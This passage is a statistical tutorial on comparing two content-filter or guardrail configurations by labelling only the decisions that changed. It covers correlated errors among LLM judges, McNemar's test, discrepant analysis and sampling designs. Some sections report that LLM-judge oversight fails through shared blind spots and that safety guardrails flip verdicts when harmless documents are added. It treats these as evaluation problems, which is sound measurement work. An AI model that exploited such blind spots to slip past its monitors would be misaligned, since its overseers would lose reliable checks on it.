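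The data consist of four counts: both block, only the first blocks, only the second blocks, and neither blocks. These add up to a known total, so only three are free to vary, which is too few to determine five unknowns. Evans makes up the difference with prior estimates of accuracy, based on earlier labelled data. The result can depend heavily on what the team puts in. Here are three accounts of the 100,000-case log, all of which fit its four counts:

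| Assumption | True violations | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither configuration blocks harmless cases, and they miss violations independently | 4,000 | 98.0% | 99.0% | +1.0 point |
| Neither configuration misses violations, and they block harmless cases independently | about 1,490 | 99.5% | 98.5% | −1.0 point |
| As in the first row, but with 6,000 more violations that both always allow | 10,000 | 92.0% | 93.0% | +1.0 point |

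In the first row, the old configuration blocks 1,500 of the 3,000 violations that the new one blocks. If their errors are independent, the old configuration blocks half of all violations. It blocks 2,000, so there are 4,000 in total, and the new configuration blocks 75% of them. In the second row, every case whose decision changes is harmless, so every added block is an error and every release is a correction. Both rows satisfy the independence assumption, but the change is an improvement in one and makes things worse in the other.

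In the third row, both configurations miss the same 6,000 extra violations. These are among the 96,500 cases that both allowed, so the counts stay the same. A team that assumed independence would still estimate that the new configuration catches 75% of violations, when it catches 30%. Its estimate of the change in accuracy would be right, because the extra violations affect both configurations equally, but the team would overlook most of the filter's failures.

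In 1980, Hui and Walter proposed getting around the shortage of data by using two populations. Each supplies three free counts, which makes six counts for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out what the method requires: the disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must be independent given the animal's true condition. A second population wouldn't reveal the blind spot in the table. If both configurations always allow a certain kind of violation, those cases look just like harmless ones in every population, and the model fits perfectly but gives the wrong answer.

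Independence often fails in medicine. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, give two reasons: severe cases are easier for every test to detect, and tests that work in the same way tend to fail on the same patients. Both reasons apply to filters. Blatant violations are easy for any configuration to catch, and an old configuration and its replacement often share a model or most of a prompt. Evans advises against pairing even two classification trees. By that standard, a prompt and its edited version on the same model are clearly too similar to pair.

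With more tests, researchers can check whether the model fits, but the usual checks are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and fitted a model that assumed independence. The model overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and sometimes by 40. One common check detected some problem with the fit in 74% of the datasets, but it pointed to the related pair in only 12% and wrongly to the other two tests in 65%.

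In one simulated setting, two tests were each right 90% of the time. They would have agreed on 82% of patients if their errors were independent, but because they missed some of the same patients, they agreed on 87%. The fitted model accounted for the extra agreement by overestimating both tests' accuracy. Even with 5,000 patients, the 95% intervals for these tests' sensitivities contained the true values only about 5% of the time.

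Models can include terms for shared errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that these terms improved the estimates substantially when they specified the right pairs of tests. Selecting the pairs automatically worked reasonably well in simple settings, but in complex ones the model often failed to converge on an answer.

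### Language models make the same mistakes

Recent studies suggest that using language models from different companies does less to make their errors independent than one would expect.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs for which the right choice was known. The models were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means errors on exactly the same pairs. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be.

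A correlation of this size would badly distort an estimate based on agreement. Suppose two models each get 8% of two-way decisions wrong:

- with independent errors, they disagree on 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7% of cases
- with an error correlation of 0.56, they disagree on 14.7% × (1 − 0.56) = 6.5%

Suppose an analyst sees two models disagree on 6.5% of cases and assumes that they are equally accurate and make errors independently. The analyst would solve 2e(1 − e) = 0.065 and estimate each model's error rate at about 3.4%, which is less than half the true rate.

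In Hossain and colleagues' tests, changing the provider made little difference to how strongly models' errors were correlated. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, but the small models were much less accurate. A vote that included them was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok.

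Two earlier studies also found that better models have more errors in common. Kim and colleagues found this across more than 350 models, even between models with different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer to each was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about as much as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.39,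 or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9% of those, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. Some of the errors are debatable because Kohli deliberately included questions on which people were divided, and the models may have sided with a large minority on those.

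*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical correlation for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the two groups may not have faced equally difficult questions.

More complex ways of combining votes recover little of the accuracy lost when votes aren't independent. Kohli tried weighting the models by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each model's error rates from how the models agree. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved, even with access to the right answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges directly. This can discount votes that tend to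 go together, but no method that uses only votes can detect violations that every judge treats as harmless.

Shared errors can even reverse the apparent effect of a change. Suppose a team uses a third model to decide which configuration was right on each of the 2,000 flips in the log. In 1,000 of them, the new configuration caught a new kind of scam that both the old configuration and the third model mistake for ordinary messages. The other 1,000 flips are half corrections and half new errors, and the third model labels all of them correctly. The change actually produced 1,500 corrections and 500 new errors, a gain of 1 percentage point. Using the third model's labels, the team would count 500 corrections and 1,500 new errors, a loss of 1 point.

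Kim and colleagues found this bias when they used some models to grade others. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong. It also overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer.

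## Labelling only the decisions that changed

To find out whether a policy change made a filter more accurate, a team only needs to label the cases whose decisions flipped, marking which decision was right. In the 100,000-case log, that means labelling 2,000 cases.

### Why unchanged decisions cancel

Unchanged decisions don't affect the net gain, because both configurations are right on the same ones:

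- right decisions by the new configuration = right unchanged decisions + corrections
- right decisions by the old configuration = right unchanged decisions + new errors

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves corrections minus new errors.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which 220 people take an established test, a new test and a *reference standard*, the best available way of telling who has the condition. The two tests disagree on 9 people, and the new one is right about 8 of them. They agree on the other 211, with both right about 204 and both wrong about 7. The new test is therefore right 212 times and the established one 205 times, a difference of 7. Applying the reference standard only to the 9 people on whom the tests disagree would have given the same difference,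 8 − 1.

Suppose a trusted panel now labels all 2,000 flips in the log:

| | Corrections | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New blocks** | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| **Releases** | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The change altered 2,000 decisions and left accuracy the same, but it shifted the mix of errors. The new configuration catches 600 violations that the old one missed and misses 100 that the old one caught, so it catches 500 more. It also blocks 900 harmless cases that the old one allowed and allows 400 that the old one blocked, so it wrongly blocks 500 more. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

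Labelling 2,000 cases drawn at random from the whole log would take as much work, but only about 40 of them would be flips. The other 1,960 labels would help the team estimate the filter's accuracy but not compare the configurations. If there are too many flips to label, the team can label a sample of them.

Some of the labelled flips will come from rerun noise. When a language model's answers on a case vary between runs in the same way under both configurations, a flip is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Noise therefore adds equal numbers of corrections and new errors on average, which makes the result less precise without favouring either configuration. Two runs of a single configuration would tend to produce an even split between corrections and new errors, like the one above, but they would also produce about as many releases as new blocks. Here there are three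 times as many new blocks as releases, so the policy change must have had some effect.

### McNemar's test

The log is only a sample of the cases that the filter will meet, so a small surplus of corrections could be luck. *McNemar's test* measures how surprising the surplus would be if a flip were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, like the toss of a fair coin. The statistic is:

z = (corrections − new errors) / √(corrections + new errors)

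If the two configurations are equally accurate, z falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. In the example, z is 0. With 2,000 flips, a split of 1,044 to 956 would have put z above 1.96.

The configurations could still differ slightly in accuracy despite the z of 0. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.09 to +0.09 percentage points.

The number of unchanged cases doesn't appear in the formula. With 60 corrections and 40 new errors, z is 2 whether the log holds a thousand cases or a million. The net gain of 20 right decisions raises accuracy by 2 percentage points in the smaller log and 0.002 points in the larger one, so a team should report the size of the gain along with the test result.

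When there are few flips, the version of the test can determine whether the result is significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a study in which doctors tested the airways of 21 children before and after a stem-cell transplant. The result changed for eight children, getting worse for seven and better for one. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034. An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives 0.070, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. A compromise called the *mid-p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues compared the tests in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The exact test was too cautious, and the mid-p test never exceeded its 5% false-alarm rate. They recommend the mid-p test for any sample size.

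The test also assumes that the flips are independent. If one spammer sent 300 nearly identical messages and the new configuration caught them all, the formula would count them as 300 pieces of evidence when they are only one.

### An update to a heart monitor

*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) uses labels on changed decisions to assess an update to a neural network at Medtronic, a medical-device company. Some patients have an implanted monitor for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. When the monitor detects an episode, it transmits a two-minute recording, and the network screens out false alarms before a clinician looks at the recording. Medtronic had retrained the network to remove more of the false alarms.

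The researchers ran both versions of the network on 4,302 episodes from 771 patients. In 272 episodes, the old network reported atrial fibrillation and the new one didn't. In 35, the new network reported it and the old one didn't. Human reviewers labelled only these 307 episodes, which saved 93% of the work of labelling them all.

Musgrove and colleagues give their results as rates, but these are enough to work out how many flips were corrections. They assumed that 2,645 of the episodes were genuine and 1,657 were false alarms. In their estimate, the update raised sensitivity from 98.8% to 99.1%, which is about 8 more genuine episodes recognised. It raised specificity from 72.7% to 87.5%, or about 245 more false alarms rejected. This gives two equations:

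- corrections − new errors = 8 + 245 = 253
- corrections + new errors = 307

About 280 of the flips were therefore corrections and 27 were new errors. Accuracy rose by 253 / 4,302, or 5.9 percentage points. McNemar's z is 14.4. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the formula assumes because many patients contributed several episodes, but luck is still not a plausible explanation.

### What the heart-monitor estimate borrows

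The gain of 253 right decisions depends only on the 307 labels. The new network's sensitivity and specificity also depend on the 3,995 episodes that nobody labelled. To fill that gap, Musgrove and colleagues borrowed the share of genuine episodes and the old network's accuracy from an earlier study:

new specificity = old specificity + (extra false alarms rejected / all false alarms) = 72.7% + 245 / 1,657 = 87.5%

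Only the 245 comes from the new labels. The method works if the old network performs as well on the new patients as it did on the earlier ones, and if genuine episodes are equally common in both groups.

As a check, reviewers labelled every episode in a second sample of 1,372 episodes from 331 other patients. The new network's specificity there was 88.9%, close to the estimate of 87.5%. The old network's was 81.4% (95% confidence interval 78.2% to 84.3%), well above the 72.7% the researchers had assumed. The improvement in the second sample was therefore 7.5 points, about half the 14.8 points estimated from the first.

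The borrowed figures don't quite fit the first sample either. They imply that the old network should have reported atrial fibrillation in about 3,066 episodes (98.8% of 2,645 plus 27.3% of 1,657), but it did so in 2,912. Changing either the old specificity or the number of genuine episodes would remove the mismatch:

| | Genuine episodes | Old specificity | New specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2,645 | 72.7% | 87.5% |
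| With a different old specificity | 2,645 | 82.0% | 96.8% |
| With fewer genuine episodes | 2,430 | 72.7% | 85.8% |

The two revised versions fit the counts equally well, with a net gain of 253 in both, and labels on the flips can't distinguish between them. The published confidence interval for the new specificity, 83.9% to 92.0%, doesn't reach 96.8%. It allows for uncertainty about how common genuine episodes are but treats the old network's true specificity as known. In the researchers' simulations, the intervals also became unreliable when genuine episodes were more common than assumed.

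### Flips in AI guardrails

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether seeing those documents changes how *guardrails*, the models that screen what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, judge the same answer.

Five guardrails judged 54,179 answers that eight language models had given to harmful questions. They judged each answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and five passages from Wikipedia. The passages were harmless, so a robust guardrail would have given the same verdict both times. The flip rate, or share of verdicts that changed, ranged from 5% to 15% and averaged 8.4%.

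The answers had no labels, so she and her colleagues couldn't calculate how many of these flips were errors. They took 30 flips from each guardrail and labelled all 150 by hand. Ninety-six (64%) were new errors and 54 were corrections. A surplus of new errors that large is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 3.4).

The share of new errors was 80% for Llama Guard 4, over 70% for both versions of GPT-oss, 57% for Llama Guard 2 and 33% for Llama Guard 3. With 30 labels per guardrail, the results for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 are not clearly different from an even split. The labels therefore show that the passages made three of the five guardrails worse, but not whether they helped or harmed the other two.

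The flip rate and a sample of labelled flips give a rough estimate of the change in accuracy. The formula is d(2p − 1), where d is the flip rate and p is the share of flips that are corrections. GPT-oss-20B flipped about 15% of its verdicts, and 8 of its 30 labelled flips were corrections, so its accuracy fell by an estimated 15% × (1 − 2 × 8/30), or about 7 percentage points. Only 30 flips were labelled, so the fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 points.

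The researchers took the 64% as a sign that guardrails were missing harmful content they had previously caught, but that can't explain all the new errors. The 200 labelled flips included 50 on answers to harmless questions. Of the 200, 127 were new errors, but only 107 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so at least 20 of the new errors must have been harmless answers that a guardrail newly flagged.

The share of flips that are corrections also depends on the mix of cases. When the guardrails screened questions instead of answers, the researchers already knew the right verdicts, and on average 72% of the flips on harmful questions were new errors, compared with 33% on harmless ones. The passages tended to push verdicts towards "safe", which is a mistake for a harmful question and a correction for a harmless one. A team that labels flips from a test set full of attacks could therefore reach the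 opposite conclusion from one that labels flips from ordinary traffic.

### What labels on flips can't settle

Labels on the flips show the difference in accuracy between two configurations, but not the accuracy of either one. In the log, each configuration was wrong on 1,000 of the flips. Depending on the 98,000 unlabelled cases, the accuracy of both could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. If 1,500 of the flips had been corrections, the team would know that there were 1,000 fewer errors, but not whether errors had fallen from 1,500 to 500 or from 30,000 to 29,000.

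Knowing the total number of violations lets the team calculate the changes in sensitivity and specificity, but not the level of either. If a separate survey put the total at 4,000, catching 500 more would raise sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. Wrongly blocking 500 more of the 96,000 harmless cases would lower specificity by about 0.5 points.

Some measures of performance depend on the unchanged cases even when the team only wants to know which configuration is better. One is the *F1 score*, a common measure for filters that look for something rare:

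F1 = 2 × violations caught / (all violations + all blocks)

It ranges from 0 to 1 and gives no credit for allowing harmless cases. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items. In terms of a filter, configurations A and B both block three cases and both allow four. They disagree on the other three, which A blocks and B allows. Labels show that one of those three is a violation, and the team also knows that there are four violations in all. The other three must be among the unchanged cases, but the team doesn't know which ones they are:

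| Where the other three violations are | F1 of A | F1 of B | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the four cases that both allow | 0.20 | 0 | 20% | 30% |
| The three cases that both block | 0.80 | 0.86 | 80% | 90% |

In the first row, A makes six blocks and catches one of the four violations, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 6) = 0.20, while B catches none and has an F1 of 0. In the second row, A catches all four violations with six blocks, for an F1 of 0.80, and B catches three with three blocks, for an F1 of 0.86. B is 10 points more accurate in both rows, but which configuration has the better F1 depends on cases nobody has labelled.

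Labels on the flips settle the F1 ranking in some comparisons. If both configurations block the same number of cases, the one that catches more violations among the flips has the higher F1. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also derive a test for unequal numbers. Applied to the 100,000-case log, it shows that the new configuration has the higher F1 wherever the remaining violations are, by between 0.01 and 0.25, even though the two configurations are equally accurate.

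The researchers examined 3,200 pairs of models on tasks such as detecting malware and network attacks to see how often the problem arises. Each pair judged 500 items and disagreed on an average of about 55. In the main part of the test, after all the disagreements had labels, either model could still have been ahead by at least 0.01 in F1 in about 21% of comparisons. Knowing the total number of positives cut that to about 11%. With the most efficient labelling order, about 20 extra labels on unchanged cases were enough, on average, to choose a model whose F1 was within 0.01 of the better one's.

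Unchanged decisions can also matter when an organisation cares about its worst-served group. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, make this point, although the numbers in their example are impossible. The two classifiers' error rates on the disputed cases add up to less than 100%, and at least one classifier has to be wrong on each of those cases. An example with consistent numbers is easy to construct. Suppose a filter handles 1,000 English posts and 1,000 Spanish ones, and a change flips 100 decisions in each language. In English there are 60 corrections and 40 new errors, and in Spanish the reverse:

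| Errors on unchanged cases | Old error rate, English / Spanish | New error rate, English / Spanish | Error rate in the worse group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in English, 20 in Spanish | 16% / 6% | 14% / 8% | falls from 16% to 14% |
| 20 in English, 100 in Spanish | 8% / 14% | 6% / 16% | rises from 14% to 16% |

The labels on the flips are identical in both rows, so the team has to label some unchanged cases in each language to find out which row it is in. Rittler and Chaudhuri's solution reduces the labelling needed. Because the classifiers agree on the unchanged cases, one estimate of the error rate on those cases in each group applies to all the classifiers.

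A similar problem occurs when a filter acts on its most confident predictions first and leaves the rest to people. Two models may both call a scam message harmless, but the more confident one will let it through sooner. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compared models by accuracy and by a score that averages the errors they let through over every possible cut-off. In 108 comparisons, labelling only the cases where the models disagreed always showed which model was more accurate but never showed which had the better score. The smallest set of labels that could show which had the better score covered more than half of the cases on average. A team that has already fixed its cut-off can avoid this problem by counting any move between automatic approval and human review as a flip.

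### When agreement counts as truth

Medical researchers have often tried to estimate a test's accuracy by labelling only the cases where two tests disagree, a practice known as *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect existing one and apply a third test to the specimens on which the two disagree. Where the third test contradicts the existing one, they change the existing test's result, then calculate the new test's sensitivity and specificity as if the revised results were the truth. This method is flawed because it counts every result on which the original two tests agreed as correct.

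The FDA's example with 220 people shows how much this can flatter a test, even when the third test is a perfect reference standard:

| New test | True value | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44/51 = 86.3% | 45/46 = 97.8% |
| Specificity | 168/169 = 99.4% | 174/174 = 100% |
| Errors | 8 | 1 |

Six people had the condition but tested negative on both tests, and the analysis counts them as healthy. It also counts a healthy person who tested positive on both as a correct detection by the new test. Revising the results can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so the new test can only look better. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements by coin toss would also improve the apparent agreement.

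A team that did the same with its log would treat all 98,000 unchanged decisions as right and conclude that both configurations were 99% accurate, the highest accuracy consistent with the labels.

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, and it advises researchers to apply the reference standard to some of the agreements as well. It allows that in rare circumstances an earlier study of similar patients may establish the old test's accuracy well enough to replace this step, and Musgrove and colleagues relied on that exception. The FDA also warns that labels on the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often. That warning holds for sensitivity and specificity, and for other groups of patients, but it is too strict for plain accuracy among the people tested, since the labels in the example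 show a difference of exactly 7 in 220.

The effect on published results can be large. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* evaluated a test for two bacteria that cause pneumonia. For one of them, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and specificity from 96% to 100% after the researchers retested the disputed specimens. The revised table lists 14 positive specimens, although only 13 had originally tested positive by either method, so the retesting can't fully explain the new figures.

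A majority vote can hide the same assumption. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers compared two tests for respiratory viruses, retested the disputed specimens for four of the viruses with a third method, and used the result that two of the three methods gave as the reference. When the first two tests agree, they already form a majority, so the specimen is not retested and any error they share goes undetected.

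Other researchers retest disputed specimens but keep the original results. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test matched the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements and the existing one in 31. The researchers reported these numbers but did not change the original results, because the third test had its own limitations and they had used it only on the disagreements.

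## Choosing which cases people review, and how many

A team may not be able to label all 2,000 flips. Suppose its trusted reviewers have time for 900 cases. The team has to decide how many new blocks and how many releases to send them, and whether to include any decisions that didn't change.

### How many flips to label

The number of labels depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate the share of corrections in a group of N flips to within ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence, a team needs a random sample of n flips, where:

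- n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²
- n = n₀ / (1 + n₀ / N)

Here p is the share of corrections, and the second line reduces the sample size because the group is finite. In the 100,000-case log, 40% of the 1,500 new blocks were corrections, which gives n₀ = 369 and n = 296. Among the 500 releases, the share was 80%, which gives n₀ = 246 and n = 165. The two samples total 461 labels.

The team doesn't know these shares in advance. It can plan for the worst case, a share of 50%, which requires labeling 306 new blocks and 218 releases, or it can label a few dozen of each first and use the shares it finds to set the sample sizes.

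With 461 labels divided this way, the team would know the change in accuracy to within about 0.16 percentage points. A simple random sample of 461 cases from the whole log would contain only about nine flips, and the margin would be ±1.3 points. Reducing that margin to ±0.16 points with a simple random sample would take about 23,500 labels.

The gap grows as flips become rarer. If d is the flip rate and m is the margin on the change in accuracy, the two approaches need at most roughly:

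- labels on random flips = 3.84 × d² / m²
- labels on random cases from the whole log = 3.84 × d / m²

The second figure is 1/d times the first, or 50 times at a flip rate of 2%. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proves that no procedure can improve much on the first formula. If d is at least 2m, any method of certifying that an update loses no more than m in accuracy needs a number of labels that grows as d²/m², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If d is below m/2, the team needs no labels, because accuracy can't fall by more than the flip rate.

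### Dividing the sample into groups

Sampling new blocks and releases separately is an example of *stratified sampling*, which divides the cases into groups (strata) and takes a random sample from each. The overall estimate weights each group by its size:

share of corrections = Σ (group's share of all flips × share of corrections in its sample)

In the example, the weighted average is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%. Averaging the 461 labels without weights would give about 54%, because the sample has too high a proportion of releases.

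The 296/165 split gives the same precision in both directions. A team that only wants to estimate the net gain should label cases from each group in proportion to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)). The square root is largest when the group is evenly mixed. The team would then label 362 new blocks and 99 releases, which shrinks the margin on accuracy only from ±0.16 to ±0.15 points and makes the figure for releases less precise.

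The team can divide the cases further by score. Suppose 500 of the new blocks score far above the threshold and 80% of them are corrections, while the other 1,000 score just above it and 20% are corrections. Each band is less mixed than the whole, so the team needs about 211 labels instead of 296 for the same ±5 points. If both bands had the same share of corrections, dividing them would not reduce the number of labels needed.

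Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, tested grouping cases into strata by score to estimate a single classifier's accuracy. On a large collection of news texts, random sampling took 284 labels to bring the estimate's average error to one percentage point. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size took 218, and labeling an equal number from each took 118. Equal numbers are risky, though, because on another dataset they gave a less precise estimate than random sampling for most ways of forming the strata. Proportional sampling can hardly do worse than random sampling when the strata are large.

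The best allocation depends on how mixed each stratum is, which the team learns only from labels. Kumar and Raj start with five or ten labels in each stratum, estimate how mixed it is, allocate the next batch accordingly and repeat. This reduced the variance by up to 18% compared with fixing the allocation after the first batch.

### Unequal chances of review

A team often has good reason to look harder at some flips, such as those that affect large accounts or draw complaints. It can do so without distorting the estimate if it knows each flip's chance of selection. A flip with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten flips, so the team counts it ten times:

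estimated corrections = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the reviewed flips that are corrections

This is the *inverse-probability estimator*. Suppose users complained about 200 of the 2,000 flips, and 160 of those were new errors. Reviewers look at all 200 and at a random tenth of the rest:

| | Flips | Chance of review | Reviewed | Corrections found | Estimated corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
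| **With a complaint** | 200 | 1 | 200 | 40 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| **No complaint** | 1,800 | 1/10 | 180 | 96 | 96 × 10 = 960 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | | 380 | 136 | 1,000 |

The weighted estimate is right. Half the flips are corrections, and accuracy hasn't changed. Without the weights, the team would see 136 corrections in 380 reviews, or 36%, and conclude that accuracy had fallen by about 0.6 points. If reviewers saw only the flips with complaints, 20% would be corrections and the apparent fall would be 1.2 points. Reviewing more flips with complaints wouldn't help, because those without complaints would still never be selected.

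In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) found the same bias when they chose test images on which a classifier was uncertain. Such images are harder than average, so the unweighted results overstated the classifier's error. Weighting each image to account for its chance of selection removed the bias.

The team has to record each case's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because it usually can't work out those chances later from a queue that reviewers filled by judgement. Very small chances are also a problem, because a flip with a 1-in-500 chance counts as 500 flips if it is drawn, and one such case can dominate the estimate. Kossen and colleagues gave every case a minimum chance to prevent this.

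Weights correct the bias, but the estimate can still be imprecise. In the table, the margin on the change in accuracy is about ±0.25 points, compared with ±0.18 for 380 flips drawn with equal chances. The team accepts the wider margin in order to see every complaint.

### Why some unchanged decisions need review

Labels on flips can show that the new configuration catches 600 violations that the old one missed, but not how many violations both miss. To estimate that number, the team has to review a sample of the 96,500 cases that both configurations allowed.

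Suppose reviewers check 300 of these at random and find no violations. If 1% of the cases were violations, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the true share could be anything up to about 1%. One per cent of 96,500 would be 965 missed violations, more than the 600 newly caught.

This could change what the team does next, though not which configuration is more accurate. Suppose all 1,500 cases that both configurations block are violations. The new configuration then catches 2,100 violations and misses the 100 it released, plus between 0 and 965 that both allow. Its sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 66% to 95%. At 95%, the team might turn to reducing wrongful blocks. At 66%, it would have more reason to look for the violations the filter misses.

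Reviewers would have to find no violations in about 480 cases to show that both configurations miss fewer than 600, and none in about 2,900 to show that both miss fewer than 100. A small sample is much better at detecting a large blind spot. If the two configurations shared 6,000 missed violations, as in the earlier example where reviewers could learn nothing from their agreement, 300 random reviews would find about 19.

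With 900 reviews, the team could therefore choose:

| | Cases in the log | Reviewed | Cases each review stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New blocks** | 1,500 | 296 | 5 |
| **Releases** | 500 | 165 | 3 |
| **Both allow** | 96,500 | 300 | 322 |
| **Both block** | 1,500 | 139 | 11 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | 900 | |

The 139 reviews in the last row estimate the share of wrongful blocks to within about 8 percentage points. The estimate from the third row is much less precise in absolute terms. If reviewers found a single violation among the 300 cases, the estimate would be 322 missed violations, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 1,800.

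Reviewers would probably find more violations among cases just below the blocking threshold. But if the team used 150 of its 300 reviews on the 1,000 highest-scoring allowed cases, only 150 would remain for the other 95,500. Even if reviewers found no violations in that second sample, there could still be as many as about 1,900 among the 95,500. The team can't leave out these lower-scoring cases, because violations the model misses tend to get low scores.

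### Letting each label guide the next

A more elaborate approach sets each case's chance of review by how much its label would help, and may update those chances as labels arrive. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2012) derives the selection chances that work best for finding which of two models makes fewer errors. The method favours cases on which the models disagree, and weights the results to account for each case's chance of selection. In three tests with two models each, including one of spam filters, it needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling to choose the better model equally reliably.

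Most of that saving came from concentrating on the disagreements. For the spam filters, a simpler version that sampled disagreements with equal probability did almost as well. A team comparing two configurations can therefore get most of the benefit by reviewing a random sample of the disagreements.

Kossen and colleagues' method suits the unchanged decisions better, because it estimates the error rate of a single model. A second model predicts where the first is likely to be wrong, and those cases get a higher chance of review. On image-classification tasks, the method needed about a quarter of the labels that random sampling did, or about half on the hardest dataset. Choosing cases by the first model's own uncertainty was less reliable. With a network trained on only 250 images, it did worse than random sampling, because the network was overconfident about some of its mistakes. A different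 type of model that needed little compute worked much better.

Other methods are designed to choose among dozens or hundreds of models. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that tracks the probability that each candidate is the best. Each time a case is labelled, the probability of a model that got it right rises by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε relative to those that got it wrong, where ε is a setting between 0 and 1. The method then selects the case whose label is expected to reduce the uncertainty most. Across 18 collections of models, it found the best model with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest rival method. But on a dataset where the inputs had drifted, it needed 8% to 24% more labels to find a nearly best model.

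With only two configurations, this method gives no basis for choosing among flips, because every flip changes the odds by the same factor. A case on which the configurations agree can't change the odds. The method's probabilities are also a poor measure of evidence. If ε were 0.1, the factor would be 9, and 12 corrections against 10 new errors would give odds of 81 to 1 for the new configuration, although that split would not be significant under McNemar's test. Okanovic and colleagues noticed this overconfidence and used larger values of ε. Because the labelled cases carry no weights, the method can pick a winner but doesn't estimate how much better it is.

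Such methods can go wrong when violations are rare, as they are for most filters. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from the consensus of the candidate models and updates it as labels arrive. The method did best on 18 of 26 tasks and often found a nearly best model with fewer than 25 labels. But on a dataset of toxic comments it did 2.3 times worse than random sampling, measured by the accuracy lost through wrong choices over the first 100 labels. The method's initial estimate of how common toxic comments were was too high. It also underrated the best model, because that model was 98% accurate on the majority class but only 54% accurate on the minority class.

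In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu (2026) chooses each new case from all those that remain and updates the predictions as labels come in. On eight datasets, this was usually more efficient than an earlier method that goes through cases in a fixed order. Compared with simpler methods, including uniform sampling, the extra adaptivity sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### Adding labels from a language model

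A language model can label all 2,000 flips cheaply, but its mistakes may be biased towards one configuration. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels on a random sample to measure and remove that bias. One version of the estimate is:

share of corrections = H + λ × (M_all − M_reviewed)

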